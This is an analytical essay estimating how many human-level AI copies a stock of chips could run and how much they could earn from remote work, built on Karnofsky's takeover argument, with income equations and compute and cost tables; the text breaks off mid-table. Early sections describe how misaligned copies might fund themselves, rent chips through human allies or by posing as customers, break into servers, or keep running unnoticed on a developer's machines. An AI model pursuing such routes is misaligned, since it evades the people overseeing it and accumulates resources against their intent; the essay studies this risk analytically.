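# How much large numbers of human-level AI copies could earn from remote work

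## The argument and the income equation

A human-level AI is a system that can do roughly any task a skilled person can do remotely from a computer, such as writing software, keeping accounts or answering customers. This is a premise for the estimate, not a description of current systems. Developers pay first for training, the long computation that produces the model, and then for inference, which is running the finished model and costs far less per hour of work. Each running instance, working on its own task, is a copy. Whoever holds the model can run copies on as many chips as they can get, so a single trained model can add as many workers to the economy as those chips can run.

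How much those workers could earn matters for safety as well as for labour markets, because an AI could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. If copies of a misaligned AI could do paid work and spend the pay on computing, the AI would be self-funding. Its earnings would cover its computing bill and buy more computing.

### Outnumbered rather than outsmarted

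Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the argument its best-known form in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). Earlier writers had mostly argued that AI would be dangerous because it would be superintelligent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, imagined a system with "cognitive superpowers" that could redesign itself, hack into software across the world and invent weapons no army could resist. Many readers doubt that intelligence alone would make an AI so powerful. Karnofsky instead assumes that each AI is only about as capable as a person.

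Karnofsky also assumes, without explaining why, that AIs turn against people, and that they coordinate. His conclusion depends on both assumptions. If a developer trains the first human-level AI around 2036, the computing power used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. By his comparison, that is over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population, which he puts at about 5 billion.

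Karnofsky writes that since the copies can do human-level work, they can probably "make more money and buy or rent more hardware" to run more copies, and that the population could quickly reach billions. People might rent the hardware with the profits. An AI operating alone might rent it through human allies or by posing as an ordinary customer, since cloud companies do not ask their customers to appear in person. In a second feedback loop, the copies research ways to run more of themselves on the same chips.

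Karnofsky gives no wage, computing price or growth rate for the step where the AIs make money. He says it is "hard to say" how quickly a population of AI copies could do so, but thinks it quite possible that they would amass huge resources quickly. Whether he is right depends on quantities that one can try to estimate.

### 317 million years of work

The number of copies comes from a division in one of Karnofsky's footnotes. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. (Because chips differ in speed, analysts often add them up in H100-equivalents, one of which is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip.) Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 FLOP and that one copy runs on 10^14 FLOP/s:

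10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP/s = 10^16 seconds

A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so this is 317 million years of running time, which he rounds to 300 million.

The result is 317 million years of work, which corresponds to 317 million copies running at once only if the chips need a full year to perform 10^30 operations. If the training run took 100 days, the chips used for it could host about 1.2 billion copies at once, which would do the same amount of work in another 100 days (own calculation). These years count continuous work, including nights and weekends. In working years of 2,000 hours, the total is about 1.4 billion (own calculation), provided that a copy works at human speed.

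Both inputs are adjusted versions of figures from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). In that forecast, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train a "transformative" model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, explains the term as a model whose many copies would together change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra had no such model to measure, so she based her estimates on biology, chiefly the computing power of the human brain.

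Karnofsky describes his 10^14 FLOP/s as a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. That matches her figure for the brain, about 10^15 FLOP/s, a quantity Joe Carlsmith had examined in a report for Open Philanthropy. Her figure for the model is ten times higher, centred on 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which a model processes as much data as a person does in one second. Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI* that the extra factor of ten allows for digital brains being less efficient than biological ones. His copies therefore need a hundredth of the compute that Cotra's model figure implies.

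Cotra's estimates of training compute depend on what she called the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience a model must go through before anyone can tell whether a change made it better or worse. Her median is 10^31 FLOP for short horizons (up to about 17 minutes), 3 × 10^34 for horizons between 17 minutes and about 1.7 weeks, and 10^38 for longer ones. Karnofsky's figure of 10^30 is near the 30th percentile of her short-horizon distribution, and is about ten times what she expected to be available for a training run in 2036.

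| Inputs | Training (FLOP) | Running one copy (FLOP/s) | Years of work (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's | 10^30 | 10^14 | 317 million |
| Karnofsky's training, Cotra's model | 10^30 | 10^16 | 3.2 million |
| Cotra, short horizon | 10^31 | 10^16 | 32 million |
| Cotra, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 10^16 | 95 billion |

Karnofsky remarks that Cotra's central assumptions would give a higher figure than his. This is true if we use her medium or long horizon, but the short horizon with her model figure gives a result ten times lower.

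The spread is too wide for a forecast, but Karnofsky calls the framework a "bounding exercise" and treats a single AI from a single giant training run as a simplification that keeps the example concrete. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, another piece on the same framework, he says that transformative AI will almost certainly not arrive that way. He expects narrow systems to broaden gradually as money and data flow in. The part of the argument that holds without the simplification is the ratio of training to running computation. If training an AI takes vastly more computation than running it for a year, then whoever has enough computation to train one can also run many copies.

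The ratio can change, though. Cotra's median date for transformative AI, around 2050, now looks late. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress, which Cotra estimated at about 30% a year but which was later measured at about 200%. Better algorithms bring the date forward, but they can also shrink the first workforce. If they cut the training requirement to 10^28 FLOP and left the running requirement unchanged, Karnofsky's division would yield about 3 million years of work rather than 317 million (own calculation). Later counts avoid this division. For instance, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) starts from the number of tokens a company's models process in a day. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word.

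### Why income matters more at human level

An AI that could gain power by inventing new technology would have little need to earn money. Bostrom lists vast wealth among the things a superintelligence could generate, but he also lists self-improvement and advanced weapons, and for an AI with those, money could be useful but not essential.

A human-level AI has no such shortcut. One copy can do about what one skilled person can do, which is not enough to threaten a state, so the whole danger comes from having many copies, and these require chips that cost money. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky said that one can make the entire case for extreme concern while assuming that AI never becomes smarter than a human. (He also disclosed there that he is married to the president of Anthropic, an AI company.) He compared the situation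 to economic history. For most of history, more people had more ideas, which produced more resources, which supported more people. This loop broke a couple of centuries ago, when richer families stopped having more children. With AI, more resources would again lead to a larger population, because their owner can turn them directly into more AIs.

AIs could also get chips without earning wages. Karnofsky describes AIs that break into servers, or that keep running on their developer's machines while appearing to do their assigned work. These routes depend on security holes and on nobody noticing. Paid work in principle needs neither, and from outside it might look like a group of people renting servers for their business. Paid work would matter most if people were deliberately keeping the number of AIs small. Karnofsky describes that situation with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman,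 "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks," because anyone who could rent a large amount of computing power could then start a large population of AIs.

He also mentions trading in financial markets as a source of income. This is harder to estimate than income from remote work, where pay rates are visible. A trader's gains depend on being better than other traders, and AIs with human-level skill would not necessarily be better.

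### From one hour of work to a year's income

The simplest way into the income equation is to follow one hour of work. The inputs here are illustrative, not measurements.

A client offers pay of **w** = $40 an hour for some bookkeeping. An hour here means a human-equivalent hour, which is the amount of work a skilled person does in one hour, however long the AI takes. A copy that does that much work in six minutes has still done one human-equivalent hour.

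The acceptance rate, **p**, is the share of attempted work that a client would find good enough to accept and pay for. If p is 0.5, an attempted hour earns $20 on average.

The seller doesn't keep all of this pay. A freelance marketplace takes a commission, a payment company charges a fee, and a person who lends their name and bank account will probably want to be paid too. The share of pay left after these fees is **k**. With k = 0.8, the seller keeps $16 of every $20.

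The running cost, **c**, is the cost of computing for one human-equivalent hour of attempted work, and it is subtracted from the average pay. The chips use as much electricity on rejected work as on accepted work, so p multiplies the pay but not the cost. If c is $4, the average hour leaves $12.

Three more symbols turn the hour into a year. **H** is the number of human-equivalent hours that one copy can supply in a year. A copy running around the clock at human speed supplies 8,760, and one that works twice as fast supplies 17,520. **u** is the share of those hours for which the copy finds a buyer. With H = 8,760 and u = 0.5, one copy nets $52,560 a year. **N** is the number of copies. Together:

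**Net income = N × H × u × (k × p × w − c)**

Because u is outside the brackets, it scales the cost as well as the pay. That is correct only if the operator of the copies rents chips by the hour and stops renting when there is no work. An operator who owns the chips or has signed a long lease also pays for idle hours, so the equation becomes N × H × (u × k × p × w − c). In the example, the average over all hours, busy and idle, falls from $6 to $4. (This slightly overstates the loss, since an idle chip uses less electricity.) Owning chips can still be worthwhile if it makes c low enough. An owner has already paid for the chips, so when some are idle, the owner gains from any job that pays more than the extra electricity costs. A renter would turn that job down unless it also covered the rent.

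For rented chips, an hour of work makes money when k × p × w is greater than c. Dividing both sides by k × w gives the break-even condition:

**p > c ÷ (k × w)**

With the figures above, a copy would cover its computing costs if clients accepted 4 ÷ 32, or 12.5%, of its work. If computing cost $16 an hour, clients would have to accept half the work. At $40 an hour, no acceptance rate would be high enough, because even flawless work would bring in only $32. If the owner finds buyers for only half the hours, the threshold doubles from 12.5% to 25%.

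The condition does not depend on N. A million copies of an unprofitable worker lose a million times as much, so a large population doesn't help until one copy can cover its own costs. The condition treats p as an average over all attempts, which understates the profitability of a copy that can tell in advance which jobs it will fail and decline them. But it may overstate profitability by counting a rejected job as merely unpaid, because after a bad enough failure the seller may have to give a refund, suffer a damaged reputation or lose the account.

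Gross income is what clients pay, N × H × u × p × w. Net income is what remains after fees and computing costs, and only net income can pay for additional chips. In the example, clients pay $20 per hour sold, of which $4 goes to fees and $4 to computing, so gross income exceeds net income by two thirds. A higher running cost would make the gap much wider, and gross income can be very large even when net income is negative.

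The money an AI earns also differs from the money it controls. When a company runs the copies, clients pay the company, and its shareholders may spend the profit on more copies or on something else. Karnofsky expects this arrangement by default, with people creating AIs in huge numbers because it is profitable. A misaligned AI can fund its own growth only with money it can direct, either through an account it operates or through a person who acts for it. That could be all of what it earns, some of it, or none.

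## How many copies a stock of chips can run

The number of copies, N, depends on how much computing power exists and how much one copy needs. Estimates of the world's computing power at a given date agree to within a factor of about two. Estimates of what one copy needs differ by more than a factor of a hundred, so they account for most of the uncertainty in N.

### The chips in operation

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some of these chips were not yet running, because data centres take time to install them. If a chip starts running one quarter after its sale, about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at that date, or about 12 million if it takes two quarters.

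Five developers of advanced models used well under half of this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
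| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million (own calculation). Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed the electric power of its data centres year by year, and Epoch used that to estimate its number of chips. In 2025 OpenAI used roughly half of its computing for inference and half for research and training. Most of the world's remaining chips are probably used to recommend posts and advertisements, run less prominent models, or serve the customers of cloud companies.

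The stock of chips that limits N depends on who runs the copies. A developer can run its model on all the chips it controls, but a misaligned AI that has to rent chips can use only those that cloud companies have available, which are far fewer than the world total.

All of these numbers go out of date quickly. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Sales growth has slowed since the surge of 2023. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

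### OpenAI's chips, counted in workers

The oldest way to estimate how many copies a stock of chips can run is to divide the chips' total computing power by that of a human brain. Karnofsky used a similar method to reach his figure of 317 million years of work. The method assumes that an AI needs about as much computing power as a brain to do the same work, and nobody knows the brain's computing power with any precision.

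Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate for OpenAI uses data on existing models instead. The researchers estimated how many people it would take to match what OpenAI's models could do in a day, on tasks the models could already perform. They first estimated how many tokens the models generate, in two ways.

For the first estimate, the researchers used press reports to put OpenAI's total at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, with 44% of it, or 480,000, running models for users. They assumed that chips achieve 5% to 30% of their peak speed during inference, which leaves about 10^25 FLOP a day. A model performs about two FLOP per token for each active parameter (a learned number that it uses to produce that token). The researchers guessed that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so it would need 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. At that rate, the chips could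 generate roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

They also estimated tokens from usage. From a reported 2.6 billion ChatGPT messages a day in June 2025, they extrapolated to about 4 billion. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus a quarter more for software that other companies build on OpenAI's models, the total is 20 trillion tokens a day. A mixture of both estimates has a median of about 19 trillion.

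Epoch supported its estimate with Google's figure of about 35 trillion tokens a day, which is of the same order. The figure is weaker support than it seems because, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) notes, Google's totals very likely include the tokens its models read as well as those they write. If the models read eight tokens for every one they write, a ratio the same paper uses for general requests, they were writing only about 4 trillion a day (own calculation).

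The next step is to estimate how many tokens equal a day of human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives 80 million workers, but only if a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought.

That assumption is unnecessary with data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems on tasks for which it knows how long humans take. GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. An eight-hour day of such work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would cover a day's work for 2.4 to 24 million people.

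Epoch combined the two conversions and got a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The top of that interval is well above the 80 million from thinking speed, which makes sense because a model sometimes needs fewer tokens than a person would, as in Epoch's example of translation.

The researchers compared this with the brain method. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, 10^25 FLOP a day is enough for about 100,000 workers. The post calls this around 500 times fewer than its own estimate of 7 million, but the ratio is about 70, or about 60 using the more precise figure of 116,000 workers.

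Even a factor of 60 overstates the gap. The brain method assumes each brain runs 24 hours a day, while Epoch's token method counts only the tokens in an eight-hour day. If the brains also ran eight hours a day, the same computing power would supply about 350,000 of them, and the gap would shrink to a factor of 20.

### Copies, workers and jobs

The same confusion can easily affect an income estimate. A copy that works all 8,760 hours of the year at human speed does the work of 4.4 employees with 2,000-hour jobs. Each of Epoch's workers falls between the two, at 2,920 hours a year, because the 19 trillion tokens arrive every day of the year.

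The table converts every result for OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents into all three units (own calculations from Epoch's inputs).

| Method | Workers at 8 hours every day | Copies running nonstop | Jobs of 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, 10^15 FLOP/s | 350,000 | 116,000 | 510,000 |
| METR tasks, 8 million tokens a day | 2.4 million | 0.8 million | 3.5 million |
| Epoch's combined median | 7 million | 2.3 million | 10 million |
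| METR tasks, 0.8 million tokens a day | 24 million | 7.9 million | 35 million |
| Thinking speed, 240,000 tokens a day | 79 million | 26 million | 116 million |

In the income equation, N and H have to come from the same column. Combining N = 7 million from Epoch's headline with H = 8,760, which assumes that each copy works around the clock, overstates income threefold.

Of the methods in the table, the one based on METR's tasks fits the income equation best, because METR measures work in the same unit as H. But all the tasks are software tasks, and the token counts come from one model. Multiplying an hour's tokens by eight also assumes that a day-long project uses tokens at the same rate as eight hour-long ones, which is doubtful if the model has to keep going back over earlier work.

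Workplace data are at least consistent with the range. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million written tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for about 5 million. But these employees work alongside the AI, and nobody has measured how much of their work it replaces.

### What each copy keeps in memory

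An estimate based only on token counts ignores memory, a limit that matters more as tasks get longer. A model working on a task stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written, in what engineers call the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole history at each step. While a copy is writing, its cache has to be in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged with an AI chip. Copies on the same machine share one set of the model's parameters, but each has its own cache, so memory limits how many can run at once.

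This example uses Epoch's figures for Kimi K2.6, a model that anyone can download (own calculation). A rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips has 20.7 terabytes of HBM, and the model's parameters take up 0.5 terabytes. Each copy also needs a cache of about 35 kilobytes per token, or 4.5 gigabytes for a history of 128,000 tokens. The remaining memory therefore holds about 4,500 copies, or 62 per chip. With a history of 8,000 tokens, it would hold sixteen times as many.

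How much the copies can earn depends on how fast they work as well as how many fit in memory. To write one more token for every copy, the rack has to read nearly all of its memory, which takes 36 milliseconds at the rated speed. Each copy could then write at most 28 tokens a second. In tests, real systems reached only about 30% of the rated speed, or about 8 tokens a second and 30,000 an hour. Based on METR's tasks, 30,000 tokens is only 2 to 18 minutes of skilled work. A common technique, in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check, can up to triple the writing speed.

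*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), a summary of a longer report by Li for Epoch, uses memory supply to estimate how many copies could run worldwide. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the scarce part in making AI chips, so Li calculated how many GB300-equivalent chips could be equipped with the HBM projected to ship from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied that by the number of agents one such chip can run at once. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model like those behind current coding assistants, so it corresponds to a copy, though not a human-level one.

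The report's entry in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives an estimate of 33 to 171 million concurrent agents for frontier models, the most capable ones. Li and Bye add that these agents would work as many hours a week as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. This is the same estimate in different units, since an agent working nonstop works 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works 40, a ratio of 4.2.

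With DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open model, the same hardware would run about 1.9 billion agents, 11 to 58 times as many as with frontier models (own calculation). Each chip can run more copies of a model that uses fewer parameters per token and compresses its cache. The number of copies may also be harder to measure for frontier models. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, Li could use published tests of how many users a machine serves. Developers of frontier models keep such details secret, which is presumably why his report also draws on the cost of an hour of agent work. If that cost includes the developer's profit, the range for frontier models is too low.

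Both counts apply only if the hardware does nothing but run copies. Epoch AI cautions that its memory data covers chips shipped rather than chips deployed, that some may never enter service, and that older ones wear out. Developers also need chips for research and training. In their revenue estimate, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the computing serves paying customers. At that share, the frontier count falls to between 7 and 34 million (own calculation).

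A machine can, however, serve more copies than its HBM can hold at once. SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip industry, notes that operators move the caches of long conversations to cheaper memory or to disks. They can do the same with a copy's cache while the copy waits for a program to finish or a client to reply, then move it back when the copy resumes work.

### Why H100-equivalents undercount copies

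H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic, but agents with long histories depend heavily on memory. Newer chips with more and faster memory therefore run more copies than their rating suggests. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the capacity to run agents had grown nearly twice as much as arithmetic capacity, which rose 2.6-fold.

*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a comparison of all AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold by the second quarter of 2026. Epoch's index is calculated for an agent that already has 262,000 tokens in its cache and adds about 1,000 with each request. By this measure one GB300 can do the work of eight H200s, an older Nvidia chip, although its advantage in arithmetic is much smaller. The index overstates what operators get in practice,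 as a GB300 delivered only about half of the predicted output when Epoch checked the index against the model Kimi K3.

Epoch also expects slower growth from here, because the latest change in chip generation was unusually large. The next, to Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, should multiply inference capacity per chip by about 2.2 rather than by eight. Even so, new chips can run several times as many copies as old chips with the same number of H100-equivalents, a difference that a count based on arithmetic performance alone will miss. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models and hardware, has begun to measure the number of agents per megawatt directly.

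### Number against speed

The same chips can run many slow copies or a few fast ones. The clearest worked example is in *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the computing forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research. The example is a model with 10 trillion parameters running on 1,000 large inference chips that a leading company might design for itself by 2027. Together, the chips would equal 100,000 H100s in arithmetic and 200,000 in memory speed.

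To write a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. One read serves a whole batch of copies, which makes large batches efficient, but the chip must also read every copy's cache, and each copy waits while it does. In Dean's slow arrangement, each chip has its own instance of the model, shared by 440 copies. For each token, the chip reads 16 terabytes at 720 terabytes a second, so each copy writes 45 tokens a second. In the fast arrangement, ten chips run one instance shared by only ten copies, and each copy writes 1,350 tokens a second.

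| | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, all copies (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many and slow | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| Few and fast | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

A copy in the fast arrangement works 30 times as fast, but the chips can run only 1/440 as many copies, so they produce about a fifteenth of the output. Output falls because fewer copies share each read of the parameters. An operator who only wants to earn money from ordinary remote jobs would therefore run many slow copies, unless clients paid much more for quick delivery. Speed matters more in research, where each discovery may have to wait for the previous one, and Dean expects companies to value speed and the number of copies about equally there.

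For the first quarter of 2027, Dean projects 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens a second, which he describes as about 20 times human thinking speed. For the last quarter, the table in his forecast lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, on a model that has shrunk to 2 trillion parameters, while the summary at the top gives about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Running the copies would take only 6% of the leading company's computing. The later figures assume the scenario's very rapid progress, but the forecast of chip supply has held up so far. Dean expected a world total of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that manufacturers had sold 20 million.

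A copy running at 230 tokens a second, or twenty times human thinking speed, writes 828,000 tokens an hour. If it used tokens as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks, it would do between 0.8 and 8 hours of skilled work in that time, not twenty (own calculation). A forecast that multiplies the number of copies by their thinking speed may therefore overstate income many times over.

How fast AI copies work also depends on the task. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), an essay on a personal website, estimates that the world's computing power can support 6.8 million digital employees, assuming that they write code and documents 10 to 100 times as fast as people. It predicts that they will be no faster than people, or slower, on ordinary desktop software, with its menus and loading times. On OSWorld, a test of such tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about as often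 as people did (72.7% against 72.4%), but agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. Much remote office work is done in this kind of software, so it would be a mistake to apply a speed measured on code to bookkeeping.

Some well-known statements claim both many copies and high speed. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as expecting that the chips used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. That may be possible with enough chips, but running more copies and running each one faster both require capacity from the same chips. An estimate that takes the number of copies from a setup with many slow copies and the speed from a setup with fewer fast ones counts some of the chips twice.

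### If the first human-level AIs need far more computing

The counts based on tokens or memory all use existing models, none of which can do everything a skilled remote worker does. The first AI that can might need much more computing per task, for instance because it reasons at great length, makes many attempts and keeps the best, or holds months of a client's correspondence in its cache. That would leave less computing for other copies. If each task needed enough, a company with a human-level AI could run only a handful of copies.

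Epoch's median estimate is that 480,000 H100-equivalents could run 7 million workers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 870,000 H100-equivalents for inference, assuming it used half of its total that way, and the world had about 16 million for all purposes. The table applies Epoch's ratio to these stocks to show how many copies could run nonstop at human speed. This is our own calculation, and it treats all H100-equivalents as alike.

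| Computing per hour of work | OpenAI's inference chips | All chips in operation |
|---|---|---|
| As in Epoch's median | 4.2 million | 78 million |
| 10 times as much | 420,000 | 7.8 million |
| 100 times as much | 42,000 | 780,000 |
| 1,000 times as much | 4,200 | 78,000 |

If each copy needed 100 times as much computing as a current model, OpenAI could run about as many copies as a large company has staff, far fewer than the hundreds of millions in Karnofsky's argument. At 1,000 times, all the chips in the world would run fewer than 100,000 copies. The objection is therefore serious, but it holds only if human-level work takes hundreds of times as much computing as the work current models do.

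Long input histories can account for part of such a factor. Epoch AI estimated that the world's Blackwell chips, Nvidia's 2025 generation, could have generated 20 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6 at the end of that year if each request had 8,000 tokens of input. The estimate falls to 6 billion with 25,000 tokens of input and to 500 million with 128,000, one-fortieth of the rate at 8,000. Artificial Analysis reports that coding agents routinely carry more than 100,000 tokens, so the 128,000-token case is the realistic one.

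The drop is probably smaller for real agents, however, because Epoch's calculation has the model process each request's whole input from scratch. An agent mostly rereads what is already in its cache. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, cached text accounts for more than 85% of the tokens that agents use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. Rereading it takes much less arithmetic than reading it for the first time, although the cache still takes up memory. (For the same reason, a count that divides all of an agent's tokens by a person's, and not just the ones it writes, will find far too many workers.)

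A shortage of copies would also shrink with time. If the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold a year, hardware alone would make up for a hundredfold disadvantage in three years. At the 3.3-fold annual growth of computing power in general, it would take just under four years (own calculations). More efficient models would shorten the wait. Kimi K2.6, which was available by May 2026, scores about as high on Epoch's capabilities index as GPT-5 did in August 2025, and Li's count for DeepSeek V4 Pro suggests how many more copies an efficient open model allows. Dean expects the best model to shrink to a fifth of its size during 2027, but only because in his scenario AIs are doing the research by then.

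It therefore seems quite possible that there will be few human-level AIs at first, but they seem unlikely to stay few for long unless progress in both chips and software nearly stops. In the meantime, their running cost would be a more immediate problem than their number. A copy that needs 100 times the computing for an hour of work costs 100 times as much to run, and it may not earn enough to pay for the chips it already uses.

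## What an hour of AI work costs

Developers publish what they charge per million tokens, while clients pay for hours or finished jobs. To get the running cost, c, one has to estimate how many tokens a copy reads and writes during one human-equivalent hour of work:

**c = tokens per human-equivalent hour × price per token × (1 + r) + tools**

Here r is the extra share of tokens the copy spends on false starts, and tools are whatever else it has to pay for, such as web searches or a rented virtual machine.

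### An example at list price

This example assumes that a copy writes 300,000 tokens per hour of skilled work, which is near the geometric mean of the ends of GPT-5's range on METR's tasks (100,000 to 1 million). The bill also includes the tokens the copy reads. It works in steps, writing a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next, and it rereads the history at every step. If an hour of work takes 80 steps and the history averages 100,000 tokens (both illustrative), the copy reads 8 million tokens to write 300,000.

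Most of those 8 million tokens are already in the cache, and developers charge less for them. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the MIT FutureTech group, puts the discount at about tenfold. Suppose that 7.2 million of the tokens come from the cache and 0.8 million are new. The table uses the price of DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model. From August 2026, its developer's peak-hour prices were $1.32 per million tokens read and $3.96 per million written, according to the newsletter The Signal.

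| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text read | 0.8 million | $1.32 | $1.06 |
| Cached text reread | 7.2 million | $0.13 | $0.95 |
| Text written | 0.3 million | $3.96 | $1.19 |
| Total | 8.3 million | | $3.19 |

The written tokens alone cost $1.19, little more than a third of the total. Adding 25% for false starts and $0.30 for tools to that total, both of which are guesses, brings c to $4.29.

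False starts here means tokens that the copy spends on failed attempts before it hands over the work, for instance because a program crashed and it had to begin again. If the client turns down a finished job, that belongs in the acceptance rate, p, and including it in r as well would count the same failure twice.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. DeepSeek charges half as much outside peak hours, which lowers c to $2.30 for a copy whose work can wait. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at $0.75 and $3.75 per million tokens until the end of 2026, comes to $3.13, rising to $5.96 when the price doubles in January. A top model at an illustrative $5 and $25 would cost about $19. If the copy wrote 100,000 tokens instead of 300,000, and read proportionally less, the DeepSeek figure would fall to $1.60. If it wrote 1 million and read proportionally more, the figure would rise to $13.60. This range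 is close to Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of $1 to $10 per task-hour for GPT-5.

All of these comparisons hold the number of tokens fixed, which favors the cheaper models. The Signal reports that in a test of 246 tasks by the company AlphaSense, expensive American models finished complex work for less money in total than cheap Chinese ones, because they took fewer steps and used fewer tokens. An estimate should therefore use the same model's token count and price where possible. The example above applies GPT-5's token counts to DeepSeek's prices, so DeepSeek's true cost per hour may well be higher.

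### Paying the list price, renting chips or owning them

A list price has to cover the developer's research and profit as well as the chips. Anyone who has a model's parameters can avoid paying for the research and profit by running the model on rented chips. Anyone can do this with an open model, and a misaligned AI could do it if it had copied its own parameters out of its developer's servers.

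A GB300 chip running 62 copies of Kimi K2.6, each writing 30,000 tokens an hour, produces about 1.9 million tokens an hour. At that rate, it takes about ten minutes to write the 300,000 tokens needed for an hour of human-equivalent work. If half the chip's capacity goes to reading new text and to copies that are waiting for a program to finish, that hour of work takes about 0.32 chip-hours. At an illustrative rent of $6 an hour, the chips cost $1.94, though rents have been rising.

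Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs its owner $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 2 kilowatts, the data centre holds 500,000 chips. To recover the up-front cost in five years with a 10% annual return, the owner has to take in about $10.9 billion a year, or $2.50 per chip-hour. At that rate, the same work costs $0.81.

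| | Tokens | With false starts and tools |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, list price at peak hours | $3.19 | $4.29 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, list price off peak | $1.60 | $2.30 |
| Kimi K2.6 on rented chips | $1.94 | $2.72 |
| Kimi K2.6 on owned chips | $0.81 | $1.31 |

(All own calculations. The two models differ in size and skill, so the table gives only a rough idea of the gaps.)

Renting chips saves less than one might expect. DeepSeek's off-peak price is below the cost of renting, which can happen when a developer has a more efficient model or better software for sharing chips among users. A small operator would probably pay more per hour of work than the table suggests, because keeping a rack fully used takes thousands of copies.

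Owning the chips looks far cheaper only if the owner has no better use for them. An owner who could rent them out for $6 an hour gives up that income by running copies instead. If the chips would otherwise stand idle, the only cost is running them, which is about 20 cents per chip-hour.

### Ord's hourly costs

The most careful attempt to estimate the hourly cost of AI work from test results is *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. These horizons had been growing exponentially for years, and Ord asked whether the cost of reaching them was growing just as fast. He defines the hourly cost as the cost of using a model on a task at its 50% horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. If a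 model has a two-hour horizon and a two-hour task costs $20, its hourly cost is $10.

Ord found each model's lowest hourly cost from a chart METR had published, which showed the time horizon each model reached at different budgets. He drew lines of constant hourly cost on the chart and moved them until each one just touched a model's curve. He calls the point of contact the sweet spot. Up to there, doubling the budget more than doubles the length of task that the model can do, and beyond it the returns diminish, so the hourly cost is lowest at that point. Ord couldn't use METR's total spending on each model because METR wants to know the best a model can do, so it keeps spending until the results stop improving, and sometimes long after that.

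| | At the sweet spot | At longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | $0.40 | $13 where its curve flattens |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (Anthropic) | $0.40 | not given |
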